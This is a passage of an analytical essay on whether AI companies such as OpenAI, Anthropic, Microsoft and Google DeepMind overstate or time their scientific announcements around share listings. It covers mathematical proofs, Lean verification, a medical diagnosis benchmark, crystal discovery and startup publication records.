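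Most of the damage came from replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". Sellke's wording was accurate, if easy to misread, and the executive's was false. University press offices often strengthen a paper's claims in the same way. Some critics then exaggerated too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own, but by Bloom's account it had found references, which is useful work. By January, Weil was making this more modest case himself. According to The Decoder, he said a model saves time if it can stop people struggling with a problem that somebody has already solved.

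OpenAI did not file for a listing until June 2026, almost eight months later. Earlier, in July 2025, the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July before sharing their results. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that OpenAI announced a gold-medal score nine days before that date. OpenAI had therefore both overstated a result and announced one early well before it filed for an IPO, although it did have private investors to impress.

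### First Proof

For the First Proof test, a group of mathematicians set ten problems from their own research and kept their solutions unpublished so that no model could succeed by finding an old paper. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts on 14 February 2026. The Sociable quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that at least six of the attempts, including those for problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had "a high chance of being correct".

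By 20 February, when the company published OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the number was five. Experts had found a mistake in a proof that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The two lists differ only in problem 2. (The Sociable has the count rising from five to six, but that does not fit with a withdrawn proof.)

OpenAI announced a score early, before anyone had finished checking, but it behaved much better than in October. Pachocki hedged, the company published the attempts so that others could find the errors, and it corrected its own count within a week.

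The score is a poor guide to what the model can do alone, however. The rules barred human help, but OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes prompted the model during what it called a "chaotic sprint", according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. A model's confidence is also weak evidence that its proof is correct. In the organisers' own trials, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, Scientific American reported. One of those two closely matched an existing proof.

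For a second round, the organisers ran the models themselves in a blind test instead of relying on what companies sent in, and had human referees judge the answers. This made it harder for companies to overstate their results. According to Harvard FAS, Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund the round without conditions.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody could say whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would fail at a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

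On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had found a blowup. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together as agents, reached the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to turn it into a proof that the checking program Lean could verify. OpenAI published both versions.

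Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, considered the Lean proof published with the announcement a neglected part of the story, because such proofs were "excruciatingly tedious" to write until very recently. A company that publishes one with its announcement no longer has to choose between announcing early and verifying the result first. OpenAI had its Lean verification on 6 September, two days before the public announcement.

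One of the arguments that followed was over whether OpenAI had solved the problem that matters. The official prize rules offer four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the question. A and B say that the fluid always stays smooth. C and D say that it can blow up, and they allow an external force to push it. OpenAI proved C and D. Howlett explained in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American, 21 September) that most experts had been working on a fluid with no such force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told him, "The most important problem is unsolved". Nine days after the announcement, three other mathematicians had posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force.

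The mathematician Diego Córdoba, who helped invent the method, replied that every known fluid is under some external force, so including one makes sense. Silvestre's objection still seems right about what mathematicians most wanted to know, but it applies mainly to the rules Clay published in 2000. OpenAI stated which options it had proved and that a force acted on its fluid, and it wrote that the result was "not a culmination". Bubeck was less restrained in an interview, calling it "a spectacular culmination" of a year's progress, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

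The dispute about credit was more bitter. On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had announced a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They too had checked their proof in Lean and used an external force, following Córdoba and his colleague Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then used its model to finish the work.

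OpenAI confirmed part of this. It wrote that it had started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denied having seen their work and acknowledged that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It had offered them a joint announcement. It also wrote that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Anthropic gave a firmer assurance in the enzyme dispute later that month. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) said the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

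OpenAI was fairly open about how people had helped its agents. Its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and passed the best ideas from one group to another. Readers could conclude from this account that the agents had found the proof in a search managed by people.

### What a proof checker settles

To use Lean, someone has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The program then checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If every step passes, the theorem follows, regardless of who wrote the proof, how much they stood to gain, or whether anyone can read it.

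But someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what its authors say it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about a later result. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Lean will accept a very short proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish the claim about primes. To find the mistake, a person has to read the definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

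Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is important, whose ideas it uses, or how much people helped, so a proof can pass without any of the citations it should include. In May 2026, after OpenAI had announced a genuine solution to an Erdős problem, one mathematician noticed that the solution didn't credit similar ideas in earlier papers. She said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew those papers.

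OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 372 results that solved or advanced open problems, almost all of them from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Only some had Lean proofs, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted on his blog. OpenAI had to retract a partial result on the Hodge conjecture (another of the million-dollar problems) because of a sign error. Lean's checker catches errors of that kind inside a proof, so this result had presumably not been through it.

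The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the accompanying paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She and several colleagues were certain from the first day that the result was correct, because it came with a Lean proof, but they spent weeks working out why the proof succeeds.

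Aaronson said that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, which makes its success rate roughly one in ten. Selective publication does little harm when readers know how many attempts failed, but Anthropic's enzyme announcement did not include this kind of figure.

A Lean proof also reduces the expected loss from announcing early, because it makes a correction less likely. In the earlier invented example, announcing early brought the owners $1 billion, and a correction would have cost $5 billion. If the chance of a correction falls from 30% to 0.1%, the expected loss falls from $1.5 billion to $5 million. Owners would then announce immediately whether they meant to keep every share or sell the next day, so an IPO can hardly change the decision. This reasoning applies only to errors in the proof, and a company can still lose its reputation in a dispute over credit.

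### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* steps. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed in the worst cases always grows exponentially, meaning that there is some constant *c* above zero such that no method can solve every puzzle in 2^(*cn*) steps. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis.

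According to Aaronson, the running time of OpenAI's method grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves 1/√log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So for any positive constant *c*, the method eventually takes less time than 2^(*cn*), and the hypothesis is false.

Neither algorithm offers an advantage on puzzles of any practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the faster of its two algorithms only tries every possibility until the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. OpenAI had not stated this threshold. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every possibility only above 10^10000 variables. By comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80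 atoms. The result matters a great deal to theorists, but an investor who expected faster software from it would be disappointed.

Szeider also read the statement that Lean had verified for OpenAI. It correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the one in the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) accordingly reported that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. The report is accurate but makes the gap sound more serious than it is. Even the weaker bound is below exponential, so Lean did confirm that the hypothesis is false, and only the exact running time depends on the written proof.

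Novaknown's title is more misleading. Anthropic wrote in its paper that AI models had produced the Lean proof and that other copies of the same models had reviewed it. The copies also compared it with the printed proof. But Lean, which is not an AI model, had checked the steps. If all the copies shared a blind spot, they might have missed a difference between the paper and the formal theorem, but they could not have got a false step past Lean. To reduce the remaining risk, people have to read the formal statement, as Szeider did for OpenAI's. OpenAI had also recruited three academics to organise a review, without paying them or making them sign a confidentiality agreement.

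### A race or a share sale?

Anthropic published its prospectus and its refutation on the same day, which, taken alone, looks like good evidence for the critics. According to Voss, the core discovery dates from 16 October, so the company had some choice about when to announce it. The table shows the main mathematical announcements alongside the progress of the two listings.

| Date | Announcement | Where the listings stood |
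|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's Olympiad score | Neither company had filed |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's Erdős posts | Neither company had filed |
| 14 February 2026 | OpenAI's First Proof attempts | Neither company had filed |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Both had filed confidentially |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's 372 results | OpenAI had postponed its listing |
| 26 October 2026 | Both companies refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic published its prospectus |
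| 23 November 2026 | Both companies prove VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's third day of trading |

OpenAI's timing is hard for the critics to explain. The company had postponed its own listing in September and had no reason to improve the reception of a competitor's prospectus. It might have wanted to draw attention away from the prospectus, which would be an unusual kind of IPO effect, but no evidence points to that. A race explains the shared date more simply, because a company that knows or suspects a competitor has the same result risks losing the credit with every day it waits.

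Anthropic's conduct earlier that month fits this too. On 5 October, two outside computer scientists announced new algorithms for two classic problems, based on a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. According to Aaronson, Anthropic had let them write the paper for human readers and paid them for it. He worried that this lets a company choose who speaks for its AI. Three weeks later, when OpenAI had a refutation of its own, Anthropic published one that AI models had written and reviewed. A critic could attribute the change to the prospectus, which was also three weeks closer.

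The November announcements are a better test because Anthropic had already sold its shares. VP ≠ VNP is a statement about which formulas computers can evaluate quickly using only addition and multiplication. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 grid in a few thousand steps, but the permanent, written out in full, has about 2.4 billion billion terms. VP ≠ VNP means that no shortcut makes the permanent easy to calculate for large grids. It is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

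Anthropic published its proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI followed about four hours later, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. Both proofs came with Lean versions, and they shared some ideas but differed at key steps. OpenAI had needed 17 hours just to put its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, so it almost certainly had this proof ready, or nearly ready, when Anthropic published. A company that did not want to look beaten would release its proof the same day.

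The date also makes little sense as a way to raise more money from the IPO. Anthropic had set its share price on 18 November, five days before the announcement, so the news could not change what IPO buyers had paid. If the IPO had determined the timing, the proof should have come out before the pricing, unless it wasn't finished or the lawyers wanted silence. Good news could still help employees who were free to sell, and the next block of insiders' shares was due for release on 15 December. The listing may therefore still have been a motive, but it doesn't explain the four-hour gap, as the race does.

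OpenAI's record since September supports the same conclusion. It released more mathematics after postponing its listing than before. Better models probably explain much of the increase, but the prospect of an imminent IPO cannot. OpenAI itself wrote that a rumour about other people's results had prompted its work on Navier–Stokes.

The two companies may not have been racing for scientific credit, though. OpenAI did not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and wrote that its goal was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". Being first shows customers, recruits and investors whose models are best. Comparing dates can separate the effect of a competitor from the effect of a listing day, but not a wish to be first from a wish for investors' money. OpenAI was closing a private funding round by mid-November, and its investors could read about the Exponential Time Hypothesis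 just as buyers of Anthropic's shares could.

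## Companies already listed: Microsoft's diagnostic system and Google DeepMind's materials

Microsoft went public in 1986 and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, in 2004, so neither has an IPO ahead of it. If their scientific announcements have the same faults as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, an upcoming IPO cannot be the whole cause. Microsoft's diagnostic system also offers an unusual comparison of claims before and after peer review, because the company announced it in June 2025 and published a reviewed study of it sixteen months later.

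### How Microsoft tested its system

By 2025 language models scored almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but these exams include the whole case and a choice of answers, whereas a doctor has to work out what to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests that skill using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A person or AI reads two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

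A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test was on the wrong track. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Every test adds to a bill based on the prices of an American health system.

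Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors, whose roles are to rank the most likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, object to needless expense and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, questions about hand sanitiser came before any tests, and the diagnosis was correct at a cost of $795.

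The marking was probably sound, although it looks suspicious that o3 marked the answers when the best version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3. Microsoft's in-house physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses, half of them by the system and half by human doctors. They disagreed with o3's marking five times, and four of those times they thought it was too strict. The problem was the choice of who the system was compared with.

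### Four times better than whom?

Microsoft announced the results on 30 June 2025. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, wrote that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The 21 physicians, from the US and Britain, averaged 20%.

The doctors had worked without search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, and without colleagues or textbooks. Microsoft's reason was that the cases are on the internet, so a doctor could have looked up the answers. That justifies blocking the journal's website, but it is a poor reason to ban textbooks. King and Nori also described the ban as a way to make a fair comparison with "raw human performance", but doctors treating patients can consult colleagues and reference material.

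All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, although in practice a hospital would send most such patients to specialists. The preprint's abstract calls them "generalist physicians", but the announcement calls them "experienced physicians" and "these experts" and doesn't mention that none of them was a specialist. Sumner and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy between papers and publicity at British universities.

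The announcement's first paragraph also combined results from different settings. It gave the 85% figure and said that the system reached the correct diagnosis more cheaply than physicians. But the setting that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 in tests per case, more than twice the physicians' $2,963. A cheaper setting cost about $2,400 and scored 79.9%. Microsoft gained very little by combining the two, because it could have quoted the cheaper setting alone and still claimed four times the physicians' accuracy for about a fifth less money.

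Most of the accuracy came from OpenAI's o3 model rather than Microsoft's panel. On its own, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases, at $7,850 each. King and Nori wrote that the orchestrator "boosted the diagnostic performance of every model we tested". According to the preprint, however, o3's gain in accuracy was statistically significant only when several panels worked in parallel and a final one picked the best answer. The panel mainly saved money when used with o3.

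To its credit, Microsoft disclosed in its announcement that the doctors had worked without their usual aids, that the system still needed testing on everyday illnesses and that peer review was yet to come. Nori and colleagues added that none of the 304 patients was healthy, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

These caveats were not widely repeated. In Fortune's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, Mikhail (2025) even reported that Microsoft had trained the system on the medical licensing exam, which King and Nori had mentioned only as an inadequate test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the result "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", according to *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

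Critics noticed the choice of opponents within days. Dominic Ng, a doctor, argued on social media that Microsoft had rigged the test in favour of its system (Mind Matters, 2025). "Rigged" goes too far, since Microsoft published both the rule and its reason for it. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system could recognise common diseases as well as rare ones. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected to the contest itself, arguing that the technology should make good doctors better instead of replacing them.

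### What had changed sixteen months later

*Science* published the reviewed study on 22 October 2026. Doctors could now use textbooks and the internet, and Microsoft had added a second set of cases from a large database of emergency admissions, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The most complete scores are in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The ratios in the table are calculated from the percentages.

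| | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Preprint and blog post | Peer-reviewed paper and blog post |
| MAI-DxO on the 304 hard cases | 80% to 85.5%, depending on the setting | 83% |
| Doctors without aids | 20% | 22% |
| Doctors with textbooks and internet | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO against doctors on emergency cases | Not tested | 80% against 47% |
| Advantage over doctors | 4.0 to 4.3 times | 3.8 times without aids, 2.3 times with them, 1.7 times on emergency cases |

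The system's score hardly changed, but the doctors' score rose from 22% to 36% once they had books and a search engine, so the ban on these aids accounts for much of the original "four times". If any of the doctors found the published cases online, as Microsoft feared in 2025, then 36% overstates their accuracy and the true gap is wider. Either way, the system was still far more accurate, and an honest comparison in 2025 would probably have led to the headline "more than twice as accurate", which is how Reuters reported the result in 2026.

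The new study therefore answered the objection about aids. It partly answered the one about zebras, because emergency admissions are closer to ordinary medicine, and the advantage was smaller there. Even these patients were presumably ill, so the risk of diagnosing healthy people remains largely untested. The study did not answer the objection about specialists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) pointed out that the doctors "weren’t specialists working together on difficult cases", and according to 박, TechCrunch made the same point. Nori and colleagues had themselves asked in the preprint whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

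Microsoft also responded to a complaint about withheld detail. In June 2025, outsiders had access to neither the test nor the system. With the Science paper, the company promised researchers the code for running the evaluation and estimating costs. It also began a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where, according to Reuters, the tool will first be used to help sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. A study of real patients could show whether correct answers in a simulation lead to better care.

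Microsoft's language did not become more modest when the ratio shrank. "The Path to Medical Superintelligence" was followed by Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which sounds as though the work has already begun. Suleyman, who had earlier written of a "genuine step", now called it an "important" one.

It is unclear whether peer review led to the better design. The referees may have demanded the comparison with textbooks, but Microsoft may also have run it unprompted, since it had listed the missing aids as a limitation from the start and critics had complained loudly. Either way, the less favourable figure reached the public sixteen months after the more favourable one. This is a case of early announcement by a company that had gone public almost forty years before.

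Marketing and recruitment explain the haste quite well. King and Nori mentioned that people already brought more than 50 million health questions and searches a day to Microsoft's consumer products, and they ended the post by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Promoting a future OpenAI IPO seems a less likely motive. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose model did most of the diagnosing, but OpenAI was then almost a year away from filing, and Microsoft's publicity gave most of the credit to its own orchestrator.

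### Google DeepMind's crystals

Peer reviewers were able to assess GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts new crystals, before it was publicized. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues described it in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which Nature published in November 2023. Chemists look for new crystals to use in batteries, computer chips and solar panels, but finding a useful one by trial and error is slow.

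GNoME starts from known crystals and proposes variations, such as by swapping one element for another. A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate, and a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checks the promising ones. The results then go back into training the network. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known crystals, made from the same atoms, has a lower total energy. Otherwise it will tend to break down into such a combination, although some unstable crystals, such as diamond, last indefinitely.

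By this test, GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those already on record. When the researchers also compared the new crystals with one another, about 381,000 remained stable, roughly one in six. The paper reported both figures and called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", since earlier work had identified about 48,000. Google DeepMind's blog post, titled *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, led with the larger number and compared the discovery to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

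Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, assessed the list of stable crystals in Chemistry of Materials in 2024. They called the method promising but found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for the compounds to be of any use. They also objected to calling GNoME's proposed compounds "materials", a word chemists usually keep for compounds with a demonstrated function.

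Google DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals, a number Merchant and colleagues had put at 736. Those scientists were not following GNoME's suggestions, so their work is good evidence that the predictions can be right but weak evidence that GNoME led to new discoveries. The 736 crystals are also only about 0.2% of the stable list, and we can't infer from them whether the rest can be made or would be useful.

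The dispute was mostly about what to call the results, as it would be with Anthropic's enzyme three years later. Cheetham and Seshadri did not show that the energy calculations were wrong. Their criticism undermined the claim that millions of new materials had been discovered, but Google DeepMind could have defended a claim of 381,000 candidates worth a closer look. Nobody could reasonably accuse the company of withholding detail, because it had published the structures of the stable crystals, which allowed the two chemists to examine them.

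### The robot laboratory

On the same day, Nature published a companion paper about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and take X-ray measurements of the product. Software interprets the X-ray pattern and, if the target compound is missing, suggests another recipe. Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. They chose the targets using stability data from a public database and from Google DeepMind, and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote the paper.

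Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly doubted the results within days. In 2024 he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues reviewed the compounds one by one in the journal PRX Energy and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One problem was that the software analyzed the X-ray patterns poorly. Another was that the predicted crystals gave each kind of atom its own fixed positions, whereas in a real crystal two similar metals often share the same positions at random. According to the review, about two thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered in this way, and chemists already knew many of these disordered compounds.

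Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had, but maintained that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That aim is reasonable, and the robots did run for 17 days and produce materials. However, this does not support the claim in the paper's title that the materials were new.

The A-Lab is an even better comparison than Microsoft or Google because Berkeley's laboratory belongs to the US government and has no shares to sell. The academic habit of overstatement explains the A-Lab's exaggerated claims without a stock market listing, although working with a famous company may have made the team more ambitious about publicity.

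Both papers had passed review at one of the world's most selective journals. Referees can judge whether a method makes sense and whether the data support the conclusions, but they do not repeat the experiments, and synthesising 381,000 crystals would be impractical. A crystallographer could find the A-Lab's errors in the published data, so a better choice of referee might have caught them. GNoME's main fault was using the word "discovery" too loosely, and a journal that also wants to publish discoveries has little reason to insist on a more modest word.

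### What a listed company can be compared with

These cases show that companies and laboratories overstate results and announce them early even when no IPO is planned. They do not show that an IPO has no additional effect. That would require comparing how often companies do this when they are preparing to list and when they are already listed. The Microsoft and Google DeepMind announcements cannot establish those rates, because they are only two cases and were included partly because they were controversial.

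Listed companies have financial interests too. They pay executives and researchers partly in shares, which trade every working day. A Microsoft shareholder with no lock-up can sell the morning after an announcement, so their share of a later loss (*s* in the earlier inequality) can be lower than that of an Anthropic employee who has to wait for a release date. But the gain, *g*, is probably smaller relative to the company, because Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud computing, and a small one-day rise in its share price does not bring it billions of dollars in new capital. The comparison can therefore isolate the effect of the offering, but not the wider effect of owning shares.

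The timing of announcements is less useful as evidence here than it was with Anthropic. A company that reports every quarter is always within about seven weeks of a set of results, and securities law imposes disclosure duties on it all year, so almost any announcement will fall close to some financial date. Microsoft, for example, announced MAI-DxO on the last day of its financial year, a few weeks before its annual results.

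## Theranos and the AI startups that publish little

In all the cases so far, critics had something to check. Bloom could look up the ten Erdős problems, and two chemists could go through Google DeepMind's list of crystals. Many startups with huge valuations publish too little for critics to make such checks. The most notorious was Theranos, which sold blood tests.

### Theranos

Theranos claimed that its machine, the Edison, could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies how research goes wrong, looked for the science behind it. In *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) noted that the Wall Street Journal, Forbes and several other publications had written about Theranos, but a search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, on 5 January 2015 found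 only two articles by its employees, both on unrelated topics.

According to The Stanford Daily, the company's lawyers tried to persuade him to retract or soften the criticism, arguing that Theranos was obtaining approval from the US drug regulator. He refused. That October the journalist John Carreyrou exposed the faulty technology, and in 2018 Theranos closed without ever listing its shares. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

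Ioannidis had noticed only that a company making extraordinary medical claims offered other scientists nothing to examine. He had no inside information and had not shown that the tests failed. MedCity News' *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* quotes him as later saying that if Theranos had been open to peer review, its problems "would have been clear early on". That may be too hopeful, since Nature's referees missed the A-Lab's errors, and people who lie to investors can also lie to referees. But a paper on a blood test has to state how closely the test's results match those of an ordinary laboratory, and a hospital can check that figure by splitting some samples and testing them both ways.

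Salon's *Why “stealth research” is the bane of scientific inquiry* (2022) compared AI researchers to Theranos because both were opaque about their work. The comparison is fair with regard to secrecy, but fraud is a poor model for most AI companies. Anyone can try ChatGPT or Claude, while few outsiders could test Theranos's Edison device. None of the disputes in the earlier cases was about invented data. The repeats in the phage DNA exist, and Microsoft's system did make its diagnoses. Fraud also requires someone to know that a claim is false, whereas selective publication can mislead people even when nobody lies.

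### Forty-seven health startups

Ioannidis wanted to know whether Theranos was an exception. In 2019 he, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan counted the papers of 47 health "unicorns", startups that investors had valued at more than $1 billion. Eighteen, in fields such as digital health, AI and personal genomics, were still unicorns at the time. The other 29, mostly biotechnology and drug companies, had "exited", which in venture capital usually means being bought by another company or going public.

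The 18 current unicorns had published 425 papers, of which only 34 were highly cited. Nearly half of the 425 came from two companies, the genetic testing firm 23andMe with 107 and Adaptive Biotechnologies with 89, according to Healthcare Dive. Outcome Health, GuaHao and Oscar Health had published nothing.

The researchers found no correlation between a company's valuation and the number of peer-reviewed papers it had written, according to a news story excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Investors bet billions on health-care start-ups with paltry publication records*. But with 47 companies, a correlation must be larger than about 0.29 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers could easily have missed a weaker one. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out, for example if good papers raise a company's value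 but the companies with the most valuable secrets publish the least.

*Voice is the New Blood*, a later peer-reviewed article about startups that look for signs of illness in people's voices, overstates the finding when it says that publishing does not affect a company's valuation "in any way". A lack of correlation doesn't establish that. A smaller count was consistent with the finding, though. *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention* found relevant publications from only three of ten companies. Two of the three had two publications each, although one had raised €29.3 million and the other €0.1 million.

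Racquel Bracken of the venture capital firm Venrock objected that the 2019 study covered mostly technology companies rather than biological ones. Cahan replied that fewer than a third were digital health companies. Bracken still has a point about some of the companies that published little or nothing. Oscar Health sells insurance and Zocdoc, which had one paper, books doctors' appointments, so neither has much biology to publish.

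Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners, another investor, said that papers are only a small part of what makes private research rigorous, since investors can see confidential data. Ioannidis and his colleagues answered that showing data to investors cannot replace open scrutiny. Ioannidis also doubted that a medical degree or a doctorate equips an investor to judge every claim, because he edits a journal and has to rely on specialists for most of the papers it receives. He asked little of startups, perhaps a single well-documented paper showing that there is something extraordinary behind the valuation.

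If investors pay nothing extra for papers, a company about to sell shares would have little reason to rush one into a journal. It could issue a press release and publish no paper, which would be a different distortion from the one critics of AI listings usually describe.

### 317 AI startups

Ioannidis turned to AI companies in a July 2026 preprint covering 317 startups. Together they had 1,389 papers and 688 preprints, or between six and seven items per company. That average is not typical, because more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI alone received about 40% of all citations.

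A paper counted only if its first or last author worked for the company. In many sciences the first author did most of the work and the last author leads the group, so the rule limits the count to research that the company led and excludes papers to which its staff only contributed. The A-Lab paper, which two Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote, would not count towards Google DeepMind's total under this rule.

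The bigger problem is that the count excluded blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies publish much of their science. Anthropic's August study of protein design would add nothing to the company's score because it appeared as a blog post, even though a thin paper in a minor journal would add one point.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* when they compared the research of five large AI companies with that of six American universities. OpenAlex, a large open database of papers, contained nothing from Anthropic, so a count from it alone would have suggested that Anthropic, like Theranos, published little or nothing. They therefore collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' own websites. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, Anthropic had 62 papers and OpenAI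 64.

When a company publishes on a website instead of in a journal, it chooses the date and the wording, and no referee can ask for a missing comparison. But other researchers clearly read this work. In the same data, the five companies had about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22. Companies that publish little therefore fall into two very different groups, many that release almost nothing and a few famous laboratories that release influential work on their own terms.

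The famous laboratories have also become more secretive. Semafor reports that technology companies once attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 started a commercial race, the leading companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. The wish to protect trade secrets is enough to explain this secrecy, without any influence from the stock market.

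### Publishing only the good news

Unlike trade secrecy, which hides how something works, selective publication hides whether it works or what harm it does. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe how technology companies can publish selectively without breaking any rule of science. The companies' researchers usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. If managers approve flattering studies more readily, the published results can give a false overall picture even if each one is true.

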